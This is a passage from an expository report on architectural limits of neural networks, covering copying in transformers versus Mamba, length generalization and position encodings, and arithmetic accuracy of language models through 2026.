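Jelassi and colleagues compared the two designs in 2024. They first proved that a transformer with only two layers can copy very long strings. Their construction labels each position in the string with the n tokens before it. To produce the next token of the copy, the network takes the last n tokens it has output, finds the position with the same label, and outputs the token there. With n = 2, for example, a network that has just output K7 finds the position after K7 in the original and outputs the token there, Q.

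The first layer builds the labels with attention heads that each attend to only a certain number of recent tokens. One head averages the last t tokens and another the last t + 1. Multiplying each average by its number of tokens gives two sums, and their difference is the token t places back. The second layer compares the labels and puts nearly all its attention on the match. The first n tokens of the copy have no complete label yet, so the network finds them by their distance from the markers.

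The method can fail only if the same n tokens occur twice in the string. For a random string of length L, the probability of this is less than

L² / Dⁿ

For 1,000 random letters and n = 8, that risk is less than one in 200,000. With one more token in the label, the network can copy strings about five times as long at the same risk. The network therefore needs to grow only with the logarithm of the string's length, although it still has to store every token while it works.

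A construction proves only that suitable weights exist, so Jelassi and colleagues tested whether training finds them. They used transformers and Mamba models with about 160 million weights each, and an LSTM with 40 million, the largest LSTM they managed to train. On strings of up to 30 letters, Mamba needed ten times as many examples as the transformers, and the LSTM needed a hundred times as many. On strings of up to 300 letters, Mamba needed about a hundred times as many examples as the transformers, and the LSTM did not learn the task.

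The difference was even clearer on strings longer than those used in training. After training on up to 50 letters, all the models could copy strings of that length. Beyond it, the accuracy of Mamba and the LSTM fell to zero almost immediately, while the transformers declined gradually, at a rate that depended on how they encoded position. A transformer with the encoding from the two-layer proof remained almost perfect up to 1,000 letters.

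To test whether this transformer worked by matching labels, the researchers planted repeated sequences in the strings. Repeats of up to four tokens made little difference, but accuracy fell when they were five tokens or longer, as one would expect from a network that looks up about five tokens at a time.

Another pair of tests, which separates copying from recall, required the models to find a short key in a string and output what followed it. When the key came after the string, the models had to retain the whole string, and Mamba and the LSTM did poorly on strings longer than those in training. When the key came first, both could ignore whatever did not match, and they did the task perfectly at every length, beating some of the transformers. Their fixed memory was therefore a handicap only when the input did not show in advance what they would need to retain.

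In their last experiments, Jelassi and colleagues used language models that other researchers had already trained on a large collection of text. They compared Pythia, a family of transformers with 410 million to 2.8 billion weights, with Mamba models of similar sizes. Mamba was slightly better at predicting text, but the smallest Pythia model was much better than the largest Mamba at repeating passages from the web. When they shuffled the words, which makes a passage harder to compress, the largest Mamba did not copy any 300-token passage correctly.

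The same weakness showed up in more practical tasks. Given a list of names and phone numbers and asked for one of them, the smallest Pythia beat the largest Mamba on lists of 70 or more entries. On questions about a paragraph, the largest models of both kinds did about equally well when the paragraph was short, but Mamba got worse faster as paragraphs grew longer.

These results support the idea that a fixed-size memory is one cause of the problem, but probably not the only one. Jelassi and colleagues note that the large Mamba models had enough bits to store the passages they failed to copy. They proposed building hybrids that give a state space model some way to access earlier text.

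### What one attention layer adds

Trockman, Harutyunyan and colleagues tested such a hybrid on a small scale in *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall* (2024). An eight-layer Mamba failed to learn to copy strings of 50 characters. When they replaced its fourth layer with a single attention head, the network copied strings of both 50 and 100 characters perfectly. The head had learned to attend directly to the next character in the original string.

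They then asked how much of this a pure Mamba could learn. In a Mamba layer, the influence of an earlier token j on the output at position i is roughly

Cᵢ · (Aⱼ₊₁ × … × Aᵢ) · Bⱼ

where Bⱼ describes what the layer stored for token j, Cᵢ describes what it is looking for now, and each A is a factor between 0 and 1 by which the memory fades at one step. In the networks that failed, the layers responded only to the recent past. Trockman and colleagues started training with every A close to 1, so that old tokens hardly faded, and with B and C similar to each other, so that the layer behaved more like attention.

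This changed only the starting weights. Mamba 2, the improved version of the model, had struggled to learn strings of 1,000 characters, but with the new starting weights it could copy strings of about 4,000 almost perfectly if it had trained on that length. A memory of size 32 now did about as well as one of size 512 had without the change. A string of 4,000 random letters contains about 19,000 bits, while each layer of this network stores more than 100,000 numbers, so its memory was still far from full. Much of Mamba's trouble with copying had therefore been a failure of training. Some of the trouble remained, since the networks could handle strings twice as long as those in training but not much longer ones.

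Pure state space models have not closed the gap since. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that Mamba needs a longer context before it continues a repeated pattern, whereas transformers can copy tokens immediately. *Where Should a Gate Look?* (November 2026) still tests recall in small models on sequences of 128 tokens. It also proves that, for a simplified one-dimensional memory, gates that depend only on the input cannot do the induction heads task, while gates that depend on the memory's own state can.

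Developers of large models mostly added attention instead. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot's Kimi Linear, both from 2025, have one attention layer for every three layers with a fixed memory. Developers choose such ratios for good results across many tasks, so copying alone may need a smaller share of attention layers. In Trockman and colleagues' small network, one layer in eight was enough. The attention layers still have to store every token, so a hybrid reduces the memory and computation that attention requires but doesn't eliminate them.

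### The verdict on copying

As of December 2026, the limitation is fixed only in practice. The language models people use generally have attention in at least some of their layers, and they can copy easily. In Jelassi and colleagues' tests, a Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights already copied random letters almost perfectly. The fix came from a change in architecture. Anyone who predicted in 1997 that neural networks would soon copy long sequences had to wait 17 years for the Neural Turing Machine, and longer for a design that worked at scale. Large hybrids arrived much faster. Jelassi and colleagues called for them in February 2024, and in March AI21 released Jamba, a hybrid of Mamba and attention layers with 52 billion weights. A state space model can also use outside tools to copy, which counts as a fix in practice.

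Under the strict reading, a network with a fixed memory has to copy the string without attention or tools. It can be proved that no such network will ever copy strings of every length. Better training has already helped a great deal with strings that fit into the memory, and it may help further. A forecast about such networks therefore has to give the length of the string and the size of the memory, because lengthening the string by two symbols can take copying from possible to practically impossible.

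## Working on inputs longer than those seen in training

In the copying experiments, a network that had learned to copy strings of one length often failed on slightly longer ones, even when its memory had plenty of room. The same happens with addition and many other tasks that follow a simple rule. Length generalization means doing a task correctly on inputs longer than any seen in training. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, 2023) measured it by training networks only on examples up to a chosen length, then scoring their complete answers on longer ones.

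Having a long context window is different from being able to work on inputs longer than those seen in training. The window is the largest number of tokens a model accepts at once, and developers can extend it by training on longer texts. If those texts are 100,000 tokens long, an input of that length does not exceed what the model saw in training. Other methods extend the window of a model that is already trained, but Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, point out that these do not necessarily help with tasks where the model has to learn an algorithm. A model with a long context window may still fail to add two numbers with more digits than those it trained on.

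### The Neural GPU, 2015 to 2017

Kaiser and Sutskever (2015) claimed an early success, before the transformer, in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*. Their Neural GPU is a neural network that writes the whole input into its memory and applies the same small set of operations to all of it, repeating them as many times as the input has symbols, so longer inputs get more steps. After training on binary numbers of up to 20 bits, the best models added and multiplied numbers of 2,000 bits, and Kaiser and Sutskever found no errors. For each result they had trained 729 models with different settings and random starting points, and usually only a few of them worked at 2,000 bits.

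A year later, Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016) found errors when they tested the same design on numbers chosen to cause long carries, in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*. Adding 1 to a row of twenty 1s in binary, for example, sends a carry through all twenty places. Networks that got more than 99% of long random sums right did not reliably get these right. Random tests almost never include such a long carry, because a carry in random binary numbers travels k places with probability 2⁻ᵏ, or about one in a million for 20 places. Another network multiplied decimal numbers of up to 100 digits almost perfectly but could fail at 2 × 2 if both numbers began with a long row of zeros.

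Freivalds and Liepins (2017), in *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning*, then reported a version whose success no longer depended on a lucky training run. All their trained models had error rates below 1% on inputs 100 times longer than those in training. But long carries are rare in random inputs, so a low error rate on random inputs can still hide a failure to handle them.

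### Position encodings, 2017 to 2024

Attention compares the contents of tokens, which do not show their order, so transformers usually have a position encoding to mark it. The original transformer added a list of numbers, calculated from sine and cosine waves, to each token. Its developers wrote in 2017 that this "may" let the model handle sequences longer than those in training.

Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, tested that hope and found it was mostly wrong. A model trained on 512 tokens improved slightly when it got up to 20 more, and it began to deteriorate after 50. Their alternative, ALiBi, adds nothing to the tokens. It lowers each attention score in proportion to distance:

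score = match between the two tokens − m × distance

The slope m is fixed before training and differs between attention heads, the parts of a layer that each compute their own attention. With eight heads, the slopes run from 1/2 to 1/256. The score of a token 100 places back drops by 50 in the first head and by only about 0.4 in the last, so some heads mainly use nearby text while others can use text further back.

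Press and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. An ALiBi model with 1.3 billion weights, trained on 1,024 tokens at a time, reached 8.92 on sequences of 2,048 tokens, compared with 9.01 for a model with the sine-wave encoding trained on the full 2,048. Press and colleagues wrote that users could train on short sequences and still apply the model reliably to long ones.

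In an appendix, Press and colleagues examined why longer inputs improved the score. Researchers usually test a model on a long document by cutting it into pieces, and the first tokens of each piece are hard to predict because little text comes before them. Longer pieces mean fewer such tokens, so the average improves even if the model ignores distant text. Press and colleagues then gave every token as much preceding text as the test length allowed. An ALiBi model trained on 512 tokens had a perplexity of 17.98 at that length and 18.3 at 3,072, so it gained nothing from six times as much text. With the sine-wave encoding, perplexity rose from 18 to 360. ALiBi prevented this sharp rise, but they acknowledged that it "might not be using contexts longer than the ones it was trained on".

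Predicting ordinary text mostly requires nearby words, so it is a lenient test of how well a model handles longer inputs. Kazemnejad and colleagues used ten tasks such as copying, addition and sorting, generally training on lengths up to 20 and testing on lengths up to 40. ALiBi ranked in the middle. Rotary encoding, which many open models use, did poorly, and transformers with no position encoding did best overall. These transformers can still represent position because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. If the token at position t spreads its attention evenly, each token it attends to gets a share of 1/t, which determines t.

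This ranking did not hold for long either. In February 2024 Zhou and colleagues trained transformers to add numbers of up to 40 digits. In the best run with an encoding called FIRE, which learns how much the distance between tokens should matter, the model added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly. Transformers without any encoding got clearly worse beyond 60 digits. The best encoding evidently depends on the task and on how the data is written.

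### Fifteen tasks, five architectures

Delétang and colleagues made the broadest comparison of architectures, training on sequences of up to 40 symbols and testing on lengths from 41 to 500. They grouped their tasks by the Chomsky hierarchy, which classifies problems by the kind of memory they require. Tracking whether a string has an odd or even number of 1s is a regular task and needs only a fixed number of states. Reversing a string is a deterministic context-free task and needs a stack, a memory from which the machine can take only the top item. Writing a string out twice is a context-sensitive task and needs a tape on which the machine can reach every cell.

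Two of the five architectures were recurrent networks with such a stack or tape attached. The table gives the number of tasks on which each architecture's best run got at least 90% of symbols right, averaged over the longer test sequences.

| Task class | Recurrent network | LSTM | Transformer | With stack | With tape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular (4 tasks) | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Deterministic context-free (4) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
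| Context-sensitive (7) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The transformer did worst, although Delétang and colleagues tried five options for encoding position, including ALiBi and no encoding. On the odd-or-even task it scored 52%, where guessing gives 50%. The plain recurrent network scored 100%, because it applies the same rule at every step, so a longer input only means more repetitions. The transformer succeeded only at sorting, where the original order does not matter, and at a task that requires comparing only the first and last symbols. No architecture passed binary multiplication, square roots or equation solving.

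Delétang and colleagues suggested that these results might imply hard limits to scaling, since much more data and a larger transformer would not be enough to move the transformer up the Chomsky hierarchy. Yang and colleagues cite experiments from 2021 that also support this narrow forecast. Models with 50 million to 3 billion weights all failed to add 20-digit numbers after training on 15-digit ones. Read more broadly, as a claim that transformers would never add long numbers, the forecast would have been wrong within two years. In Delétang and colleagues' tests, transformers scored 54% on binary addition, but they had to produce all the symbols of the answer without seeing any they had already produced. The later successes came from models that wrote one digit at a time and had better position encodings.

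### Untrained positions and shortcuts

Researchers have two main explanations for these failures. One is that a long input contains positions that did not occur in training. Delétang and colleagues trained a transformer on sequences of up to 40 symbols and compared the activity of its first layer at different lengths. The activity at length 50 looked similar to that at the training lengths, but at length 150 it looked completely different, so the later layers received values unlike those in training.

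If this is the cause, training on high position numbers should help, even if the training sequences are short. *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (2023) does this by giving the tokens of a short sequence increasing position numbers drawn at random from a much larger range. It reports one comparison on lengths from 41 to 500, in which a model trained this way on up to 40 symbols reached high accuracy much sooner than an ordinary model trained on up to 500. The shorter sequences also made each training step more than seven times as fast.

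The other explanation is that the network learns a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on short inputs and wrong ones on longer inputs. *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (2022) attributes the failure mainly to such shortcuts. Transformers tend to learn strategies that process everything in parallel, and these work less well on longer inputs than a step-by-step procedure does.

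Both problems appear in a small experiment from March 2026. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, trained a one-layer transformer on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, in the form 49+07=056. It got 92% of them right, but 0.08% when Shintani added a leading zero to each number, as in 049+007=0056. The network had already seen every combination of two digits and a carry, so the new layout alone made it fail.

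Adding sums in the longer layout to the training data raised that score to 44%, but the network still got none of the real three-digit sums, such as 241+320, right. In a sum of two-digit numbers, the hundreds digit of the answer is 1 if there is a carry and 0 if there is not. Further tests indicated that the network had learned to treat this position as a signal for a carry, and still did so in three-digit sums, where the position should have held the sum of two digits. Adding examples aimed at this mistake weakened the tendency, while adding the same amount of ordinary data did not. The model was tiny, and a larger one might learn a better rule from the same data, but the experiment shows that fixing the position encoding is sometimes not enough.

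### Adding numbers of 100 digits and more

By 2024 addition had become the standard test, and three groups reported large gains within four months. All three wrote the numbers backwards, with the units digit first. A model that writes the answer from left to right can then work out each digit from two input digits and the previous carry, as people do on paper.

Zhou and colleagues also put a letter before each digit to mark its place, so that 42 + 39 = 81 became a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1. In the best of ten runs, a model trained on up to 40 digits got more than 98% of 100-digit sums completely right. The other runs varied widely, although all ten had learned the shorter sums perfectly, so performance on short sums did not predict performance on long ones. Zhou and colleagues then trained 15 models, using three sets of starting weights and five orderings of the data, and found that the order alone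 could change the result greatly. In this experiment, a forecast of success would have come true for the best run but might not have for a typical one.

In May 2024, McLeish, Bansal and colleagues introduced Abacus embeddings in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*. These embeddings number the digits within each number instead of across the whole text. The units digits of both numbers and the answer get the same position, so the network can easily line up the columns. With these embeddings, standard transformers trained on up to 20 digits got 92.9% of longer sums completely right, averaged over lengths up to 100 digits. Feeding the input in again at every layer and running the same layers repeatedly raised this to 99.1%. Both figures are averages of three runs, a stricter standard than the best of ten.

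Abacus embeddings cannot work beyond the highest digit position used in training, as McLeish and colleagues acknowledge, though they write in one of the paper's headings that the embeddings "Solve Addition". Developers can raise this limit before training. McLeish and colleagues began the numbering at a random point between 1 and 100 during training, so a 20-digit number could reach position 119. The models therefore trained on nearly all the positions they would need for long sums, even though the training sums were short, and they could handle some sums of up to 120 digits.

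Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) independently developed a similar idea in *Position Coupling*. Their models had one layer, and they counted a length as successful if median accuracy over eight runs exceeded 95%. By this measure, models trained on up to 10 digits succeeded at 70 digits, those trained on up to 20 succeeded at 135, and those trained on up to 30 succeeded at 200, the longest length the researchers had allowed for. In another experiment, models trained on up to 160 digits reached 500. The researchers also proved that suitable weights exist in a one-layer transformer for numbers whose length grows exponentially with the size of the lists that represent each token.

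Models with six layers did slightly worse than models with one to five. Cho and colleagues suspect that the deeper models had more capacity than this simple task needed and used it to learn shortcuts. If that is right, a larger network may make this problem worse.

Both methods also need someone who understands addition to tell the network which digits belong together. For a contract or a computer program, nobody can say in advance which tokens should share a position. Shintani tried simplified versions of both encodings in the tiny model, and neither helped it add correctly when only the layout changed. This is weak evidence against the full methods, which use larger models and different training, but it is a reason to be cautious about expecting them to work elsewhere.

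### Learning from longer examples of other tasks

A general language model trains on many tasks at once, some with long examples. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether length generalization can transfer from one task to another. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 16 digits, and also to do two related tasks on numbers of up to 32 digits, adding each column without carrying and marking where the carries occur. These models could often add numbers of up to about 32 digits, while models trained on addition alone failed soon after 16.

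Training on longer inputs was not enough by itself, since addition did not improve when the longer task was merely to copy the first number. The gain was largest when the two training lengths differed by no more than a factor of two, and it varied a lot between runs with different starting weights.

Cai and colleagues then took versions of SmolLM, a language model with 360 million weights, saved at different points in its training on ordinary text and code. They trained each version further on short sums and short mazes. Versions already trained on more text did better on longer sums and mazes. Ordinary text may therefore contain enough related material to help with tasks that look quite different. This makes progress through scale more plausible than Delétang and colleagues' experiments suggested, because their networks learned each task from scratch. It also makes such progress harder to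 interpret, since the model may be reusing something it learned from longer inputs elsewhere in its training.

### State space models with a pointer

Tools offer another way around the limit. *To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi and colleagues, 2025) gave models a pointer that they could move left or right over the text to read one token at a time. The tool did no arithmetic. The training examples showed every step of pen-and-paper addition, including each movement of the pointer, for numbers of up to five digits. After this training, the state space model Mamba and an LSTM both added 1,000-digit numbers without a mistake. Transformers trained on the same examples failed on numbers longer than those in training.

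This reverses the result for copying, where transformers did better because they keep every token. With a pointer, a network needs to store only its place in the procedure and what it has just read, which fits in a small fixed memory. Results were weaker on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the number of moves grows exponentially with the number of discs. The best Mamba model trained on up to 8 discs solved 49% of puzzles with 12.

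Malach and colleagues also proved two theorems about models with a fixed-size memory. The theorems apply to tasks, such as adding random numbers, in which the number of different answers needed to cover a given share α of cases grows without limit as the problems get larger. On such a task, a model that can only write out its reasoning, or can use a tool only once, has an error rate of at least 1 − α for all problems above some size. As with copying, this is because a fixed memory has a limited number of states.

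If the model can use the tool any number of times, it can learn any task that a computer can carry out. Training on long enough problems keeps its error rate on all longer problems below any chosen level above zero, with probability as close to 1 as desired. The proof treats the task as a procedure in which each move depends only on the current state and the symbol under the pointer. There are finitely many such pairs, and once the training examples include nearly all that matter, longer problems contain little that is new.

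This guarantee assumes that somebody already knows the procedure and has written out training examples that show every step. The learner in the proof matches strings against those examples, whereas real networks learn by gradient descent. Malach and colleagues expect a similar result to hold for gradient descent but did not prove it.

### When theory can guarantee success

Guarantees are harder to obtain without tools or worked steps. Huang and colleagues proved in 2025 that an idealised learner will eventually find the right rule for any task that the counting language described earlier can express, but their theorem does not give the training length required. The 2026 result by Yang and colleagues, that nobody can compute such a length in general, holds even when the learner receives the correct answer for every string up to the chosen length, is given a limit on the size of the program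 it has to find, and fits the examples perfectly.

The proof turns equations into programs. For example, Yang and colleagues construct a program for x · y = z that accepts a string only if the numbers of x's, y's and z's in it satisfy the equation. A set of equations has a solution in whole numbers exactly when the corresponding program accepts at least one string. If people could compute a sufficient training length, they could check every string up to that length and find out whether a solution exists. But mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can determine this for all such equations.

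The result also assumes that attention calculates with more digits as the input gets longer, but real hardware uses a fixed number. For transformers that use a fixed number throughout, Yang and colleagues found a length of training examples that is always enough. It grows exponentially with the size of the program, and they proved that some rules require examples that long. If the length were 2 to the power of the program's size, a program of size 30 could require strings of about a billion symbols. A network may still learn addition from 20-digit examples, but a forecaster cannot expect a general guarantee and has to rely on tests of the particular task.

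### Long inputs in 2026 and the verdict

Tests of the leading commercial models show how performance changes as inputs grow, but they do not measure length generalization exactly, because developers do not publish the lengths of all their training examples. In the tests from November 2026 described earlier, accuracy fell on longer lists of permutations and variable updates, though the best models still tracked 1,000 room swaps without a mistake.

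Under the strict reading, the verdict as of December 2026 is "reduced". In laboratory experiments, transformers can add numbers several times longer than those they were trained on, using one forward pass per digit of the answer. This came seven years after the first hopeful remark about position encodings, and the methods work only for particular tasks and up to a length the designers set in advance. A position encoding is arguably also part of the architecture, in which case even these results do not meet the strict standard.

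Under the practical reading, whether the limitation is fixed depends on whether ordinary software can do the part that gets longer. It is fixed in practice when a model only has to list the steps for a small program, as in one part of Lee's room-swap test, but only reduced when the model has to do all the work in writing. A forecast that the limitation will soon disappear should state the test length and, if anyone knows it, the length of the longest training example. The test should also include awkward cases such as long carries, because the Neural GPU passed every random test its developers gave it in 2015 but would have failed a test with long carries.

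## Arithmetic

The networks in the addition experiments learned only addition, whereas general language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text. Since OpenAI presented GPT-3 in 2020, people have disagreed about whether such models would ever do arithmetic reliably.

Exact calculation and mathematical reasoning are different skills, and success at one is poor evidence about the other. Language models now prove major theorems, but proofs rarely require multiplying long numbers. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) note in *AI-rithmetic* that AI systems had won medals at international mathematics competitions while models still made mistakes when adding two numbers. Forecasts about MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, are about reasoning rather than exact calculation.

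### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

OpenAI tested GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion weights, on arithmetic by putting some solved problems in the prompt and asking for the answer to a new one. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of GPT-4, with 100 problems of each kind and no solved examples.

| Digits in each number | GPT-3, addition | GPT-4, addition | GPT-3, multiplication | GPT-4, multiplication |
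|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 29% | 82% |
| 3 | 80% | 100% | not reported | 43% |
| 4 | 26% | 99% | not reported | 13% |
| 5 | 9% | 100% | not reported | 5% |

A version of GPT-3 about a tenth the size of the full model had scored only about 10% on two-digit multiplication, so size helped. In 2020 a forum post, *Predictions for GPT-N*, extrapolated from GPT-3's eight model sizes and forecast that about half of the tested skills, including arithmetic, would keep improving as models grew. The forecast came with a caveat that eight measurements left a lot of uncertainty.

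A forecast that larger models would fix arithmetic could mean that they would get more short sums right, or that they would learn a procedure that works for numbers of any length. GPT-4's results on addition confirmed the first, weaker claim. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from scale. GPT-4's results on multiplication gave sceptics of the forecast plenty of evidence.

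### Forecasts from 2023

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates published *The Age of AI has Begun* on 21 March 2023, a week after GPT-4's release. He listed wrong answers to math problems among several weaknesses of AI, and blamed them on trouble with abstract reasoning. He said none of the weaknesses was a fundamental limitation and expected to see them "largely fixed in less than two years and possibly much faster". That set a deadline of March 2025, but Gates did not say what would count as "largely fixed".

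Yann LeCun, a computer scientist then at Meta, took the opposite view in a talk that spring. According to *Summary of Yann LeCun’s talk at Northeastern* (2023), he said language models were not good at arithmetic, that their answers diverge exponentially from the correct ones, and that this was not fixable with the current architecture.

In October 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus criticised a paper that claimed a language model could solve mathematical problems without a calculator. The paper's model, MathGLM, had 2 billion weights and had trained on 50 million examples. It got 85% of five-digit products right, compared with 5% for ChatGPT, but a version a quarter of the size reached 83%. In *Math is hard*, Marcus argued that such models do well on problems similar to their training examples but never learn the procedure itself. He thought combining them with other software might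 well work, but wrote that "LLMs on their own remain stuck".

A commenter in the forum discussion *GPT-4 Multiplication Competition* wrote that no version of GPT, including 5, 6 and 7, "will ever be a 100% accurate calculator" unless developers moved away from the current way of building them. No finite test can establish an accuracy of exactly 100%, so nobody could prove this forecast wrong.

### Why the middle digits are hard

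Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, investigated why these models fail. Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at 0. In 12 × 34, this gives a₀ = 2, a₁ = 1, b₀ = 4 and b₁ = 3. Column k of the answer collects all the products of two digits whose positions add up to k:

sₖ = Σ aᵢbⱼ, for all i + j = k

Adding the carry from the column to the right, rₖ₋₁, gives a running sum, ĉₖ. Its last digit goes into the answer, and the rest carries over to the next column:

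ĉₖ = sₖ + rₖ₋₁

cₖ = ĉₖ mod 10

rₖ = ⌊ĉₖ / 10⌋

| Column | Products | Carry in | Running sum | Answer digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The answer digits, read from the bottom up, are 408. A person working on paper would write the carried 1 above the next column. A transformer that writes only the answer has no such note, and it cannot determine the carry from the digits it has already written, because column 1 would also show a 0 if the running sum had been 0 or 20. It has to recompute the carry or retrieve it from its internal results at earlier positions.

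Multiplication gets much harder as the numbers get longer, especially for the middle digits of the product. When both factors have four digits, the fourth column from the right adds four products, and the carry into it depends on six more. Carries can be as large as 35, as in 9999 × 9999, whereas adding two numbers never produces a carry above 1.

Even so, a fixed number of layers is enough in principle to multiply numbers. Multiplication is in TC⁰, so the theorem about tracking five people's room swaps in one pass does not apply to it.

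### Learning to multiply without written steps

Bai and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to multiply four-digit numbers. After standard training on 80,800 problems with their answers, units digit first, it got less than 1% of new answers completely right, although about 81% of the individual digits were correct. Neither much longer training nor a 12-layer network helped.

The network quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, and later the third-lowest, but it never learned the four in between. Gradient descent was stuck at a local optimum, a set of weights that small adjustments could not improve even though much better weights existed.

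The same two-layer architecture got all 1,000 test problems right after a different kind of training, called implicit chain of thought. At first, each training example includes the worked steps between the question and the answer. For 12 × 34, the steps are 48, then 360, then the running total 408. After every pass through the data, the procedure deletes a few more tokens from the beginning of the steps, until only the question and answer are left. Because the network must still produce the right answer, it gradually learns to do the deleted steps internally.

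Bai and colleagues then examined how the successful network worked. In its first layer, each attention head attended to one digit from each factor, and the network stored information about their product at that position. The second layer retrieved the products it needed for each digit of the answer. The researchers could also read the running sum much more accurately from this network's internal values than from the failed network's.

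This suggested a more direct repair. They went back to training without worked steps but added a second target, the running sum:

total error = error on the answer digits + λ × error on the running sums

The constant λ determines how much the second target matters. With this addition, the two-layer network got 99% of four-digit products right.

These results show that the obstacle was learning. The University of Chicago news article *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* attributes the failure to the lack of an architecture that can store and retrieve intermediate results, but the networks that failed had the same architecture as those that succeeded. The article's claim that a model remains stuck however large it gets also goes too far, since Bai and colleagues themselves mention a model with 2 billion weights that levelled off at 95%.

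### The search for a general solution

Only someone who already knows how to multiply can supply the running sums. Bai and colleagues acknowledged this and wrote that they expected future work to provide a generic solution for tasks in which distant parts of the input affect each other, but they gave no date. Research from 2026 has made some progress towards such a solution.

Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained a six-layer transformer on a million four-digit products without worked steps. When they wrote the digits without spaces, the model got 1% right. With spaces between the digits, it got 89% right in the best of three runs and about 80% in the others. They ran the version without spaces only once, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

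Each space may give the network a spare position where it can prepare the next digit. The network represented the carry as an angle on a ring at these positions. When the researchers replaced the internal values at one such position with values from a problem that had a different carry, the answer digit changed to match the new carry in up to 84% of cases, so the network was using this information.

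Adding spaces requires no knowledge of multiplication, so it is more general than supplying running sums. But Satariyan and colleagues tested only one size of network and one task, and they included extra training examples with many carries. The spaces contain no written intermediate results, but they do add forward passes, so it is debatable whether this method meets the strict reading.

Wei (2026), *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, changed both the architecture and the layout of the numbers. Wei used a cellular automaton, a grid in which every cell updates from its neighbours by the same rule. After training on binary numbers of up to six bits, a network with 321 weights got every tested product right, even with factors of 4,096 bits (more than 1,200 decimal digits). Transformers and Mamba learned a single step of the procedure perfectly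 but failed when they had to repeat it on larger grids.

Wei concludes that multiplication looks like a problem of distant connections only when the numbers are written in a line, and is not inherently one. But the grid starts with the product of every pair of bits, so the network only has to line the products up and add them. Someone who understands long multiplication has to design that layout. Wei also cites an earlier experiment in which careful choices of digit order, network depth and training examples raised a transformer's accuracy on five-digit products from 0% to 99.9%, though only at that fixed length.

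### What deployed models can calculate

In August 2023, the blog post *ChatGPT (4) can do 3-digit multiplication* showed that GPT-4 could multiply three-digit numbers when given suitable instructions, so users did not have to wait for a network that could do it in one pass. The prompt contained the multiplication table and examples of splitting numbers, such as turning 23 × 45 into (20 + 3) × (40 + 5) and adding up the products.

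OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, wrote out steps without such a prompt. In November, Yuntian Deng, one of the developers of implicit chain of thought, said in an interview for AIhub's *Why ChatGPT struggles with math* (2024) that GPT-4o had struggled even with four-digit multiplication, while o1 struggled with numbers of more than nine digits. He still called this a major flaw, because a student who can multiply nine-digit numbers can easily move on to ten-digit ones.

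*LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal test, uses seven products, from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. In May 2025, OpenAI's reasoning models got all but the last right. In a June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all seven right on all five attempts at each, scoring 35 out of 35. Qwen 3.7 Plus scored 34, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored 10.

This is weaker evidence than 35 different problems would be. Seven successes in seven independent trials would put the lower bound on the success rate at only 65%. The last product uses the digits 1 to 9 in order, so its answer may well appear in training data. The published results also don't show whether the models used tools or how much they wrote before answering. The improvement since 2025 is uncertain for the last product, because a rounding error in the original test's expected answer could have caused a correct response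 to be marked wrong.

Long additions have produced conflicting results. In January 2026, the question *Will any language model trained without large number arithmetic* resolved as "yes" on Manifold, a site where people bet on forecasts. The question was whether a model trained only on smaller numbers could generalize to large-number arithmetic by 2026. Its creator allowed written reasoning and accepted Claude Opus's success with 100-digit numbers, but outsiders can't check whether the model had trained only on smaller numbers.

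A month later, Bie and colleagues published a much larger test. For every length from 1 to 100 digits, they asked each model to add 100 random pairs of numbers and write just the answer. Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all became clearly less accurate as the numbers got longer. Gemini did better when it could run code, though it sometimes failed to use the tool or miscopied the result. These models are now out of date. The test falls between the strict and practical readings, because a reasoning model can write hidden steps before it answers.

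Two kinds of mistake explained 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 88% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 63% of GPT-5's. Sometimes the model misaligned the numbers, as if one had shifted a few places sideways. The way the text was split into tokens probably contributed. GPT-5 processes digits in groups of three, and it was more accurate when the numbers' length was a multiple of three, which leaves no shorter group at the end.

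The other kind of mistake was a close carry error, in which a column adds up to 9 or 10 and the model gets the carry wrong. For example, it might begin the answer to 11 + 19 with a 2, or the answer to 10 + 19 with a 3. Bie and colleagues concluded that scaling alone was unlikely to solve the problem, but that tools or specific training probably could.

### Do errors compound?

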